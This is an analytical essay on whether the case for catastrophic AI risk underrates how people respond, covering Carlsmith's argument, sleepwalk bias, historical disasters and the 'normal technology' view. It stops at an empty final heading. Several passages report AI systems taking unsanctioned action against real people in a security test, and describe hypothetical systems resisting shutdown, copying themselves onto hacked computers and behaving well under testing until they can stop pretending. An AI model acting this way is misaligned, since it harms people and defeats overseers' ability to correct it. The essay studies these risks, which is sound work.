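# Whether the case for AI risk is too pessimistic about human agency and adaptability

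## What the disagreement is about

Governments, companies and academics disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe from which humanity would never recover. Much of the argument is about how capable the machines will become and what they will do, but some of it is about how people will respond. Critics of the gloomier forecasts point out that societies regulate dangerous products, fix faulty systems and build defences, and they suspect that the forecasters have left most of this out. The forecasters reply that AI might surpass human abilities so far and so quickly that the usual responses would fail.

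The dispute is over how much the "societal response" to AI risk will achieve. The term covers everything people do to lower the risk, including safety research, regulation, pauses in development and defences against attack.

### The argument for catastrophe in four steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a study he wrote at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, set out the case for concern in six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. They condense into four steps:

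1. Developers build AI systems that outperform the best people at work that brings power, such as science, strategy, engineering and persuasion.
2. Some of these systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers and users did not intend.
3. The misaligned systems are able to overpower the people who oppose them.
4. People fail to prevent this, and the result is an existential catastrophe.

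Writers on the subject often describe the systems in step one as superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Chess programs already beat every human player, but only at chess. A superintelligence would have a comparable advantage in law, medicine, programming and military planning as well. Carlsmith sets a lower threshold, requiring superiority only at some set of tasks that bring significant power.

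Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a slow one lasts years or decades. The speed matters because people can prepare for a gradual change but have little chance to prepare for a sudden one. The intelligence gap is the difference in ability between the most capable AI systems and the people and institutions trying to control them. Carlsmith illustrates this by comparing catching your children in a lie with catching an adult much smarter than you. People can also narrow the gap by becoming more capable themselves, for example if a government uses trustworthy AI systems to do some of the checking.

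In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls "astonishing". The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that users of the proof-checking language Lean certified it within a day. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also tested two OpenAI models on a hardened simulated network, with their cyber safeguards disabled. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, counts 12 runs for the newer model. Carlsmith expected both scientific research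 and hacking abilities to matter, though neither result amounts to superintelligence, which would require such performance across nearly all cognitive work.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) illustrates misalignment with the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that he could not eat. Developers can make the same mistake by rewarding the wrong thing. They can also reward the right thing and still end up with a system that has learned the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

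A system that goes to the wrong place for a coin is far from overpowering anyone. The usual argument connecting the two, which appears again in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), is that power helps with almost any aim. Whatever a system is trying to do, it will achieve less if someone switches it off and more if it has extra money and computing power. So a capable system with unintended aims could have reasons to resist correction even though nobody gave it a hostile goal. Carlsmith stresses that whether it would succeed depends on the strength of the opposition as well as on the system's ability. He expects the world that meets such systems to have better means of detection and defence than the world of 2021, some of which will be AI systems.

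Carlsmith uses "correction" for what people do once a system has begun to seek power. Some corrections would be easy, such as shutting down a system after laboratory staff notice that it has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet. It would be far harder to eradicate a system that had copied itself onto an unknown number of hacked computers. People lose control only when they can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a security test in July 2026, and staff contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it.

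An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future. It need not involve a single ruling machine. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees are powerless relative to humans even though no one person or institution runs the world. Swoboda and colleagues, by contrast, count only extinction. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) includes a collapse in human numbers and a loss of people's ability to direct their own lives, but excludes a world in which AI systems hold political control and leave individuals a good deal of freedom. Because these definitions differ, two authors' probabilities may be for different events and so not directly comparable.

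Published versions of the argument do not always list human failure as a separate step. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists capability, misalignment, power-seeking and existential consequences, and includes the failure of human resistance in the last. Listing it separately makes the assumption about people easier to examine. But society's response also affects the other steps. Governments can forbid or delay certain systems, researchers can find ways to detect and prevent misalignment, and operators can limit what a system can access. Bengio and colleagues note that a system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

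Cappelen and colleagues ask how humanity might survive, and they identify four main ways. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful; humanity could ban the research; the systems could become powerful but have goals that keep them from destroying humanity; or people could reliably detect and disable any that would destroy it. People have little to do only in the case of scientific barriers.

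The probability of catastrophe is the product of the probabilities of the four steps, each conditional on the earlier ones. If each probability were 80%, for illustration, the product would be about 41%. If the societal response lowered each to 50%, the product would fall to about 6%, so moderate success at every step would greatly reduce the risk. But efforts at different steps may fail together. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare humanity's protections to slices of Swiss cheese, and the comparison is reassuring only if the holes in one slice are independent of the holes in the next. Competition between developers could make the holes line up, because a company racing its rivals has reasons to build sooner, test less, give its systems wider access and explain away bad signs.

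### Warnings and predictions

A doctor tells a patient with a serious infection that he will die without treatment. This is a warning, a statement of what will happen if nobody acts. If a colleague asked the doctor to bet on the outcome, she would probably bet on recovery, because she expects the patient to take the drugs and the drugs to work. Her bet reflects an all-things-considered prediction, a statement of what will happen given the actions people will take.

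The relation between the two is simple arithmetic:

P(death) = P(treated) × P(death if treated) + P(untreated) × P(death if untreated)

If 98% of such patients accept treatment, 5% of treated patients die, and 90% of untreated patients die, the overall chance of death is 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.90, or about 7%. The doctor was therefore right both to warn that patients usually die without treatment and to be optimistic about survival, because most patients accept treatment.

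Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, argues that people who write about future disasters often slide between predicting a disaster and saying that it will happen if nobody acts. He calls the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avert a foreseen disaster "sleepwalk bias". He also sees why someone might prefer to make a prediction. Everyone knows that a warning will prompt some action, so "disaster will come if we do nothing" may alarm nobody, whereas a flat forecast of disaster could frighten people into preventing it, which would make the forecast wrong but perhaps useful.

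With any alarming statement about AI, it is therefore worth asking which kind it is. Carlsmith's estimate is a prediction. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he put it at more than 10%. His premises cover whether humanity's corrective efforts would suffice, and he thought they "might well", so a critic can object only that he gave human action too little weight, not that he forgot about it.

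The arithmetic also separates two reasons for pessimism that are easily confused. People may refuse to act on a danger, or their response may not work or may come too late. Critics who appeal to human agency mostly address the first, arguing that people seldom refuse to act when the danger is plain. Those who fear a large intelligence gap mostly worry about the second. Evidence that societies nearly always respond to visible dangers would count heavily against the first worry but much less against the second, since past responses did not have to work against an opponent more capable than the people responding.

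### Two kinds of response

People can respond to dangerous AI by changing which systems developers build and release. A company might decline to train a model with a certain ability, release it only to vetted customers, or train it to refuse harmful requests, and a government might require any of these. People can also change the rest of society so that the same AI does less harm. This second approach, downstream adaptation, takes as given which capabilities exist and who has them. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) compare the two approaches to cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway in climate policy.

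Road safety is a more everyday example. Better brakes change the car, while speed limits and safety campaigns change how people use the roads. Bernardi and colleagues credit these limits and campaigns with part of the fall in pedestrian deaths. Similarly, to reduce fraud involving AI, a developer can train a model not to write deceptive emails, and an employer can train staff not to fall for them.

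The claim that society "will adapt" could refer to controlling what developers build or to adapting downstream, and these approaches have different weaknesses. Control over what developers build works best when there are few developers. As training costs fall and more organisations can produce a given capability, more of them have to cooperate, and Bernardi and colleagues argue that policing ever smaller actors would be both difficult and undesirable. Such control also limits beneficial uses, since a model that knows no virology is less useful to medical students as well as to would-be bioterrorists. Downstream adaptation avoids both problems, but it takes time and requires defences strong enough to counter the threats they face. A fast takeoff would leave less time to adapt, and a wide intelligence gap would make adequate defences harder to achieve.

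This is why some writers who take the risk seriously still see more hope in acting early. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, tamperproof "Doomsday Computer" was "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues think intervention is more promising before anyone builds a superintelligence than after, because they expect a system that outclasses people at planning and persuasion to anticipate attempts to stop it. They don't think early intervention would be easy, since people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and enough of them would have to agree not to build it.

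### Where the positions part

Some sceptics about AI risk simply expect that AI will never become capable enough to threaten humanity. The critics who appeal to human agency need not believe that. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, their argument grants that superintelligence may arrive with goals that conflict with human values, and holds that people will still have many chances to intervene, because such a system would at first depend on them for energy, chips and data centres. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked of an AI bent on extinction: "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He assumed that they would then turn the computers off. (Schmidt later said that AI does pose an existential risk, chiefly through malicious use.)

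The dispute has three positions. The first is that people act against dangers they can see, and will do so with AI before it is too late. The second is that AI will spread into real use slowly enough for institutions to manage it. The third, opposed to both, is that if AI quickly became far more intelligent than humans, adaptation would fail however willing people were to adapt.

Bengio and colleagues trace experts' disagreement about loss of control to differing expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will deploy them. Most of the disagreement about human agency comes from four questions. Each is a crux, meaning that its answer would change the mind of someone in the dispute.

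- How fast will AI improve, compared with the speed at which institutions act? Carlsmith thinks that serious risk can arise without a fast takeoff, so evidence for a slow one would weaken the pessimists' case without settling the matter.
- How much power does superior intelligence bring? Carlsmith warns against treating "better than human" as though it meant "arbitrarily capable". A system that outperforms any individual may still lose to large organisations with good technology, and it may need factories, computing power and real-world experiments that take time and attract notice.
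- Can people build defences that work, and build them before dangerous capabilities become widely available? Willingness to act is of little use if no adequate defence exists, or if attackers get the capability first.
- Do warnings lead to action? Much of the optimists' case rests on warning shots, harmful or alarming events, short of catastrophe, that could prompt people to act. Carlsmith expects some, but he also thinks they may become rarer as AI improves, because more capable systems will be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would catch.

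## The argument that people act to avert disasters they can see

The critics' first argument is based more on history than on AI. Many predicted disasters never happened, in some cases because people worked to prevent them. If forecasters habitually leave out such work, their forecasts of an AI catastrophe are probably too pessimistic as well.

### Schubert's claim

Schubert gives several examples of predicted disasters in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*. Karl Marx thought the ruling classes would fail to prevent a bloody revolution, and later writers predicted environmental disasters, shortages of raw materials and chaos from the Year 2000 computer problem. Schubert believes that most or all of these could have ended in catastrophe, but that people under pressure responded with more determination and ingenuity than the forecasters expected.

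He proposes two causes. One is that extrapolating a trend is easier than predicting how people will react to it. If a city's traffic grows by 5% a year, anyone can calculate that it will double in about 14 years. It is much harder to predict whether the city will build a railway, charge drivers or let offices move to the suburbs, so the forecast tends to leave out the city's response. A commenter on *General equilibrium thinking*, an essay about how people readjust to one another's choices, connects this with what the social theorist Jon Elster calls "younger sibling syndrome", a tendency to underestimate how much others will change their behaviour when circumstances change.

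The other cause is the confusion between warnings and predictions, which is harder to escape when a frightening forecast prompts the action that makes it wrong. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p and that, once people have reacted, the true probability is

f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p

Suppose that announcing a 10% risk of disaster reassures people and leaves the true risk at 55%, while announcing 60% frightens them into cutting it to 30%. Both forecasts are wrong. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* treats this as a paradox, but a reader of that essay points out that an accurate forecast normally exists. If the true risk varies continuously with the announced risk, the two must be equal at some point, which in this example is 40%. The forecaster may still prefer to exaggerate, since announcing 100% would bring the true risk down to 10%. The essay recommends stating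 separate probabilities for the case where people respond and the case where they don't.

Schubert concludes only that people who worry about existential risk have a reason to worry somewhat less if they share this common bias, and that other reasons may outweigh it. They have thought about the risk for a long time and may have corrected for the bias, or even overcorrected. A charge of bias also cannot show by itself that a forecast is wrong. Schubert warns against doing less about the risk, because inaction can make a reassuring forecast false as easily as action can make an alarming one false.

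Correcting for pessimism about how people will respond could greatly lower an estimate of AI risk and still leave a worrying level of risk. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% without an effective response and at zero with one. If she thinks an effective response is 50% likely, her overall estimate is 20%. If the response is actually 75% likely, the estimate should be 10%.

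### Adams's law

Scott Adams, who drew the *Dilbert* comic strip, made the much bolder claim that "any disaster we see coming with plenty of advance notice gets fixed". He described this "law of slow-moving disasters" in an interview included in *Review of Scott Adams’ “How to Fail at Almost Everything and Still Win Big”*. He applied it to the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence transforms the world, which he thought was very probable and likely to turn out all right. His other examples included famine, nuclear war and running out of oil. In a blog post on global warming, quoted by the advocacy group FreedomWorks, he credited human resourcefulness with the failure of every earlier prediction of doom.

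Schubert's claim is compatible with many counterexamples to Adams's law, which a single clear one would refute. When a reader mentioned the law, Schubert distinguished his view from it. He claims only that people expect sleepwalking into disaster more often than it happens, and he allows that they may be too optimistic about existential risk overall.

Readers of the interview proposed tobacco, overfishing and the Atlantic slave trade as counterexamples. One defender replied that British abolitionists founded their society in 1787 and ended the British trade within about twenty years. A critic answered that the slavers had known what they were doing from the start, more than two centuries earlier. The same two people disagreed about whether falling tobacco death rates in rich countries count as a fix while tobacco deaths worldwide keep rising. Adams's wording doesn't resolve these disputes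 because it sets no standard for "plenty" of notice or for how soon a problem must end, so a defender can reclassify almost any failure.

Adams may also have been wrong to treat slowness as an advantage, because a slow disaster gives people less reason to use the extra time. According to a Wilson Center report on slow threats, political appointees in the US government stay for two years on average, and problems that build up over decades get low priority until a tipping point brings deaths and headlines. The response to ozone depletion is often cited as humanity's greatest environmental success, but the Environmental Law Institute lists ozone depletion among the threats that emerged fairly rapidly.

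### Disasters that did not happen

Early programmers saved scarce storage by writing years with two digits, so some computers would read 2000 as 1900. In June 1998 Senator Robert Bennett, quoted in FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*, said he didn't know whether to expect a "bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession. Organisations then checked and rewrote millions of lines of code. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, which Bennett chaired, puts American spending at about $100 billion and cites a journalist's estimate of $500 billion worldwide. When the date came, some Medicare payments were late and Hong Kong's futures exchange suffered an outage, but nothing caused serious disruption.

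The committee judged the money well spent. The economist Quiggin argues in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of it was wasted, and his best evidence is the countries that did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Eastern Europe almost ignored the problem, yet neither suffered notable failures. The committee admitted some surprise and suggested that countries that started late had caught up in the last two months of 1999, using tools and lessons from those ahead of them, and that some had switched to manual operation. Quiggin doubts that borrowed lessons could have achieved so much if safety required checking vast numbers of individual devices. The committee's own figures help his case. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2–3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as lifts, to fail, but by the last quarter of 1999 the estimate was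 0.001%.

Y2K probably caused little disruption partly because people fixed faulty systems and partly because the forecasts were wrong. Quiggin accepts that a few critical systems needed fixing, and an engineer who commented on his later essay *Y2K* recalls finding faults that would have affected a company providing pathology tests to millions of patients in Queensland. But the predicted collapse was never likely. Y2K supports Schubert less than it first appears to, because the forecasters were wrong about the size of the danger as well as about the response.

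Ozone depletion is a better example. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Scientists discovered the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, name man-made chemicals as its primary cause. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which restricts those chemicals, on 16 September 1987. Every country has since ratified it, a rare achievement according to the World Meteorological Organization's notice *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

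The Montreal Protocol has worked. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 ozone hole among the weakest since 1992. Its maximum ozone deficit was 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area since 1979, but the UN's Ozone Secretariat attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of polar winds and considers the recovery on track.

Deliberate action explains this outcome, but conditions were favorable. A few companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes became available, and the ozone layer can heal. Its ability to heal mattered a great deal because the response was slow. Thirteen years passed between the first warning and the treaty, and the international assessment of 2022 projected that Antarctic ozone would not return to its 1980 level until around 2066.

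Predictions of famine go back at least to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the food supply. The world's population has since grown from about one billion to more than eight billion. One of Schubert's readers objects that Malthus was only warning of what would happen if growth went unchecked. But in 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted unconditionally that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed millions that decade, far fewer than he predicted. Plant breeders deserve much of the credit. Governments and foundations paid them to develop high-yielding wheat and rice specifically to prevent hunger. It also helped that parents chose to have fewer children, but they did so mostly for personal reasons.

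In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues bet the economist Julian Simon that a basket of five metals, worth $1,000 at the start, would cost more in 1990 after inflation. All five became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Luck played a part, since Ehrlich would have won over many other ten-year periods. Simon was also relying on prices to change people's behaviour. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, and miners and manufacturers can profit by finding more of it or using less, even if they haven't thought about a coming disaster. No price rises in this way as an AI catastrophe approaches, so the bet has little bearing on AI.

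### Disasters that did

A Bosnian Serb nationalist shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand of Austria on 28 June 1914. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia a month later, and by 4 August Germany, Russia, France and Britain were at war too. About nine million soldiers died. As one of Schubert's readers remarks, anyone watching that month might have expected the diplomats to work something out. Each government prepared against a danger it could see, and its preparations alarmed the others. Historians still argue about how far some leaders wanted a war, but neither inattention nor lack of effort explains why it happened.

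The financial crisis of 2008 is closer to a case of people sleepwalking into disaster. The economist Raghuram Rajan had warned central bankers in 2005 that new financial products could make a collapse more likely. Yet in March 2007 Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, told Congress that the trouble in risky mortgages seemed likely to be contained. This optimistic forecast was wrong. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, and American unemployment reached 10% about a year later. Once the danger was plain, Congress authorised a $700 billion rescue in less than three weeks, which may have prevented something worse.

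Experts had warned about pandemics for years before COVID-19. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but most Western governments waited until March to restrict daily life. Early in the pandemic, infections in many countries doubled about every three days. At that rate, a two-week delay multiplies infections by 2^(14/3), or about 25. The WHO later estimated that the pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

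The Covid-19 vaccines were much more successful. Britain authorised one on 2 December 2020, less than eleven months after scientists in China published the virus's genome, and researchers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccination prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in its first year. Deliberate action greatly reduced the harm but came too late to avert the disaster. It was also lucky that years of earlier research had made such a quick vaccine possible.

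Governments signed a treaty on climate change in 1992, but annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990. Action has still made a difference, since projected warming by 2100 has fallen substantially as clean energy has become cheaper and policies have tightened. Quiggin contrasts the decades of climate research that failed to produce vigorous action with Y2K, on which governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars with almost no peer-reviewed research to guide them. So the strength of the evidence did not decide how much people did. Y2K had a fixed date, and an organisation that neglected its own computers expected to suffer for it, whereas a country that cuts its emissions shares the benefit with everyone else.

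### Why the cases cannot simply be counted

Such a list doesn't establish that humanity averts half of the disasters it foresees, because Schubert, Adams and their critics all used examples that came readily to mind, and different examples would give a different proportion. A fair test would need a representative sample of predictions, chosen without regard to how they turned out. One of Schubert's readers suggests collecting one but admits it would be hard.

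Even with a fair sample, someone would have to tell averted disasters from false alarms. The economist W. Brian Arthur illustrates the difficulty with a parable in Edge's *What Is Today's Most Important Unreported Story?* (2000). Shortly before the year 1000, a German town hires rat preventers at great expense. No rats appear, and the city fathers complain that they have paid for nothing. Quiggin describes the reverse problem, in which officials who recommended thorough Y2K repairs ran little risk because they could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong.

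Miscounting false alarms can make people look better or worse at averting disasters than they are. Suppose that of 100 predicted disasters, 60 were never going to happen, people averted 20, and 20 struck. People then averted 20 of the 40 real dangers, or 50%. An optimist who counts the 60 false alarms as successes would report 80 successes out of 100, while a pessimist who dismisses the 20 averted disasters as false alarms would report none out of 20.

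Y2K is unusual because the unprepared countries give some idea of what would have happened without the repairs. Atmospheric chemistry gives a similar idea for ozone. Adams's example of nuclear war has no such comparison, and several near misses suggest that luck helped prevent one.

Extinction adds a further problem because no one survives to record it. Imagine 1,000 civilisations that each run a 10% risk of extinction every century. After ten centuries about 350 remain (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35), and historians in each of them find no extinction in their own civilisation's past. They would find the same record if the risk had been 0.1%. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters, because some hold that a civilisation may treat its own existence as evidence that the risk was low. At the least, humanity's survival so far cannot simply be counted as a string of successes. Wars, pandemics and financial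 crises leave many survivors, so they are more reliable evidence of how people respond, although they resemble an existential catastrophe less closely.

### Which of Schubert's conditions AI meets

Schubert later added to his essay a list of circumstances that make sleepwalking more likely:

1. The disaster arrives too fast for people to react.
2. It is unclear whether the disaster will happen, or the people who could act cannot easily observe it.
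3. People can see the danger, but it is not salient enough, especially to voters, to override more immediate concerns.
4. Conflict or free-riding stands in the way.
5. The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

He also guesses that people expect a similar amount of sleepwalking in all situations. If he is right, they will be too pessimistic about the easy cases and too optimistic about the hard ones. Then whether sleepwalk bias makes forecasts about AI too gloomy depends on how many of these conditions AI meets.

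The most disputed point is how fast the danger would arrive. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, the security expert Schneier (2023) quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects the world to meet merely annoying machines long before it meets highly intelligent and belligerent ones. Schneier therefore thinks people will see new risks coming well in advance. A pessimist can reply that people may know about a general danger and still get little warning of a particular event. Europeans had discussed a great war for years before 1914, but their governments had 37 days to stop the one that came. If annoying machines precede dangerous ones by only a few months, regulators may still be investigating the annoying ones when the dangerous ones arrive. Schubert has debated the matter with the AI safety researcher Rob Bensinger, whose pessimism rests mainly on technical claims and much less on a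 low opinion of society.

In some ways AI is easier to observe than the mortgage market was before 2008. Companies and government institutes test the leading models, and a great many users can notice odd behaviour. But testers see what a model does now, which may be a poor guide to what a more powerful successor would do, and experts looking at the same results disagree about whether a catastrophe is possible. AI therefore meets this condition at least in part. *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis* adds that existential threats generally lack tight feedback, so people can't learn from them by making mistakes and correcting them. Optimists would answer that smaller accidents can supply the feedback, which is plausible if the accidents resemble the catastrophe closely enough for people to draw the right lesson.

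AI looks much less like climate change in its salience. An essay published by Oxford University Press (2014) suggests that people would already have acted on carbon dioxide if it were green and foul-smelling. AI is already visible in offices and on phones, and politicians talk about its dangers. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) notes that a speech to the EU parliament in 2023 echoed a public warning about the "risk of extinction from AI". The researcher Matthew Barnett has since argued at length against picturing humanity as inattentive. Pessimists can accept all this and still worry that the attention will go to other problems. Voters may care about jobs or children's use of chatbots and press for laws that do nothing about loss of control, and there is no fixed deadline like 1 January 2000 to focus their attention. Even so, low salience is probably the condition, of the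 five, that AI meets least.

AI development plainly involves conflict and free-riding. Suppose ten companies are each deciding whether to build a risky system. Building it is worth 5 to the company and adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would cost every company 100. A company that builds gains 5 and adds only 1 to its own expected losses, so it goes ahead. If all ten build, each gains 5 and expects to lose 10. Governments can end such races by agreeing on common rules, but they have moved in different directions. AIhub's *Top AI ethics and policy issues of 2025* (2026) reports that President Trump overturned his predecessor's order on AI safety while the EU pursued stricter rules.

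Optimists can use the same arithmetic to reply. If each system added six percentage points to the risk, a company would expect to lose 6 to gain 5, and it would stop without a treaty. A developer that lost control of its AI would be among the victims, whereas a country can profit from burning coal while others suffer most of the damage. Self-interest could therefore be enough to stop developers if the danger is large and they believe in it. Pessimists doubt that developers would believe in it, because a company that stands to gain from building AI has a strong incentive to accept a low estimate of the risk.

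Technical difficulty is the hardest condition to judge in advance, because people tend to discover it late. Optimists can point to embedded chips that failed far less often than analysts had feared and to a vaccine that took less than a year to develop, and they expect AI systems to speed up safety research as well. But Y2K programmers knew exactly what a correct date looked like and could test their repairs by setting a clock forward. A US Navy battle group successfully rehearsed the date change in 1999, according to the U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. AI developers have no equally exact description of the aims they want a system to have. They also cannot safely rehearse the moment when it becomes able to overpower them, and a misaligned system might behave well until then.

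## The argument that AI will spread slowly enough to manage

A late response can still succeed if the danger grows slowly. Governments took thirteen years to act on the first ozone warning, and the ozone layer is recovering anyway. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people will have similar time to respond to AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, predicts that AI will take decades to transform society, however quickly developers improve it.

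They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species that will determine its own future. They think people can keep control of it as a tool and adjust to it gradually, with help from regulators, professions and courts. They present this as the median outcome but give no probability for it.

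### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the improvement of AI from its use, and they divide the path from one to the other into stages:

- Invention is the development of new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Shortages of computing power slow it down, and so does researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas. For decades most of them neglected neural networks, on which today's AI is built.
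- Innovation turns methods into products. Developers have to find out how a product fails in real use, which takes a long time if failures are costly.
- Adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use a product. Users then have to change their habits and learn what the product does badly.
- Diffusion is the spread of the technology into real use across people and organisations. It may require new laws, new professional norms and differently organised firms.

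If, for example, these stages took two, three, five and twenty years, instant invention would shorten the whole process only from 30 years to 28. Real stages overlap, and lessons from use feed back into design, but the example shows how someone can expect rapid progress in the laboratory and slow change everywhere else. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the two researchers told readers not to become more sympathetic to their view because a new model was disappointing, or less sympathetic because of a breakthrough.

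Their main historical example is electricity. Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David found that the productivity gains took nearly 40 years to become visible. Factories had used one large steam engine to drive every machine through belts and gears. At first owners simply replaced the engine with electric power, which saved little. The large gains came when they arranged the whole building around the production line, which also required them to hire, train and manage workers differently. In a talk to a machine-learning conference in July 2026, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that the equivalent reorganisation around AI had barely begun, even in software engineering.

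AI could spread faster than electricity did, because most of its users already own the computers they need and can give it instructions in ordinary language. According to the guide, however, earlier technology has already delivered many of the easy gains, and the work that is still slow is often slow because of regulation or because many people have to agree. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

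Self-driving cars illustrate the delay between a promising method and a usable product. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed all human players within hours. Driverless cars improve in a similar loop, in which better driving allows more realistic tests, which produce data that improve the driving. But a company can't speed up the loop by putting thousands of cars that drive badly on the road, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that the process took over two decades.

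The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) disputes this example. The forecasting group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become superintelligent. The paper points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. It concludes that the two decades reflect how inefficiently AI systems have learned from data, and this inefficiency may decrease. That is a good reason not to assume it will always take twenty years. But even a car that learned to drive in a week would have to satisfy regulators that it was safe.

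Hospitals give a clearer example of why caution can be justified. The software company Epic developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It appeared accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it had partly learned to recognise diagnoses that doctors had made. Narayanan and Kapoor also compiled about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used simple statistical techniques that are decades old. They think concern for safety, often backed by law, keeps more complex methods out of such decisions.

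People are quick to try AI where mistakes matter less, but they use it little. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, which produces text, images and code, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The study Narayanan and Kapoor cite for these figures estimated that such use raised labour productivity, or output per hour worked, by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. This implies that AI made each hour of use about 25% more productive. At that rate, people would have to use AI for 20% of work hours to raise productivity by 5%. If that took five years, it would add about one percentage point a year to growth.

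### Why they expect risk to come from deployment

Slow diffusion helps only if AI systems can't do serious harm before anyone uses them. Narayanan and Kapoor think that risks and benefits arise mainly when people deploy a system, because it has no access to money, machinery or important decisions until then. Organisations usually grant such access in steps. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible steals them or ignores traffic laws, its owner will switch it off, and nobody will put the same system in charge of a factory. A system that takes instructions too literally should therefore fail many small tests before it reaches a position where its errors could be catastrophic.

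They expect commercial pressure to help. Of four companies that developed self-driving cars, Waymo had a reputation for caution and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber sold its self-driving unit after safety failures. Four companies are a small sample, and Tesla has also been aggressive without yet suffering comparable setbacks. The essay also gives social media as a counterexample. People can usually tell whose product failed when a car crashes, but it is much harder to show that a social media company's algorithm damaged someone's mental health, and regulators have been slow to act. AI products that cause diffuse harm may escape correction for the same reason.

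Testing in steps is also poor at catching deception, because a misaligned system that knew it was being tested could behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but they regard it as an engineering problem that developers can solve by improving monitoring, using AI tools and examining a system's internal workings. Their confidence depends partly on their view that AI won't become much more capable than people assisted by AI. If it did, a good record on minor tasks would be weak evidence of how it would behave on major ones.

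Kapoor and Narayanan did not intend their argument about slow diffusion to cover deliberate misuse. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they point out that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. A criminal can use a new model to attack a hospital on the day the model is released, even though the hospital may need years to approve a diagnostic model. For misuse, they rely on resilience, which is society's capacity to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks.

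### Adoption and jobs in 2026

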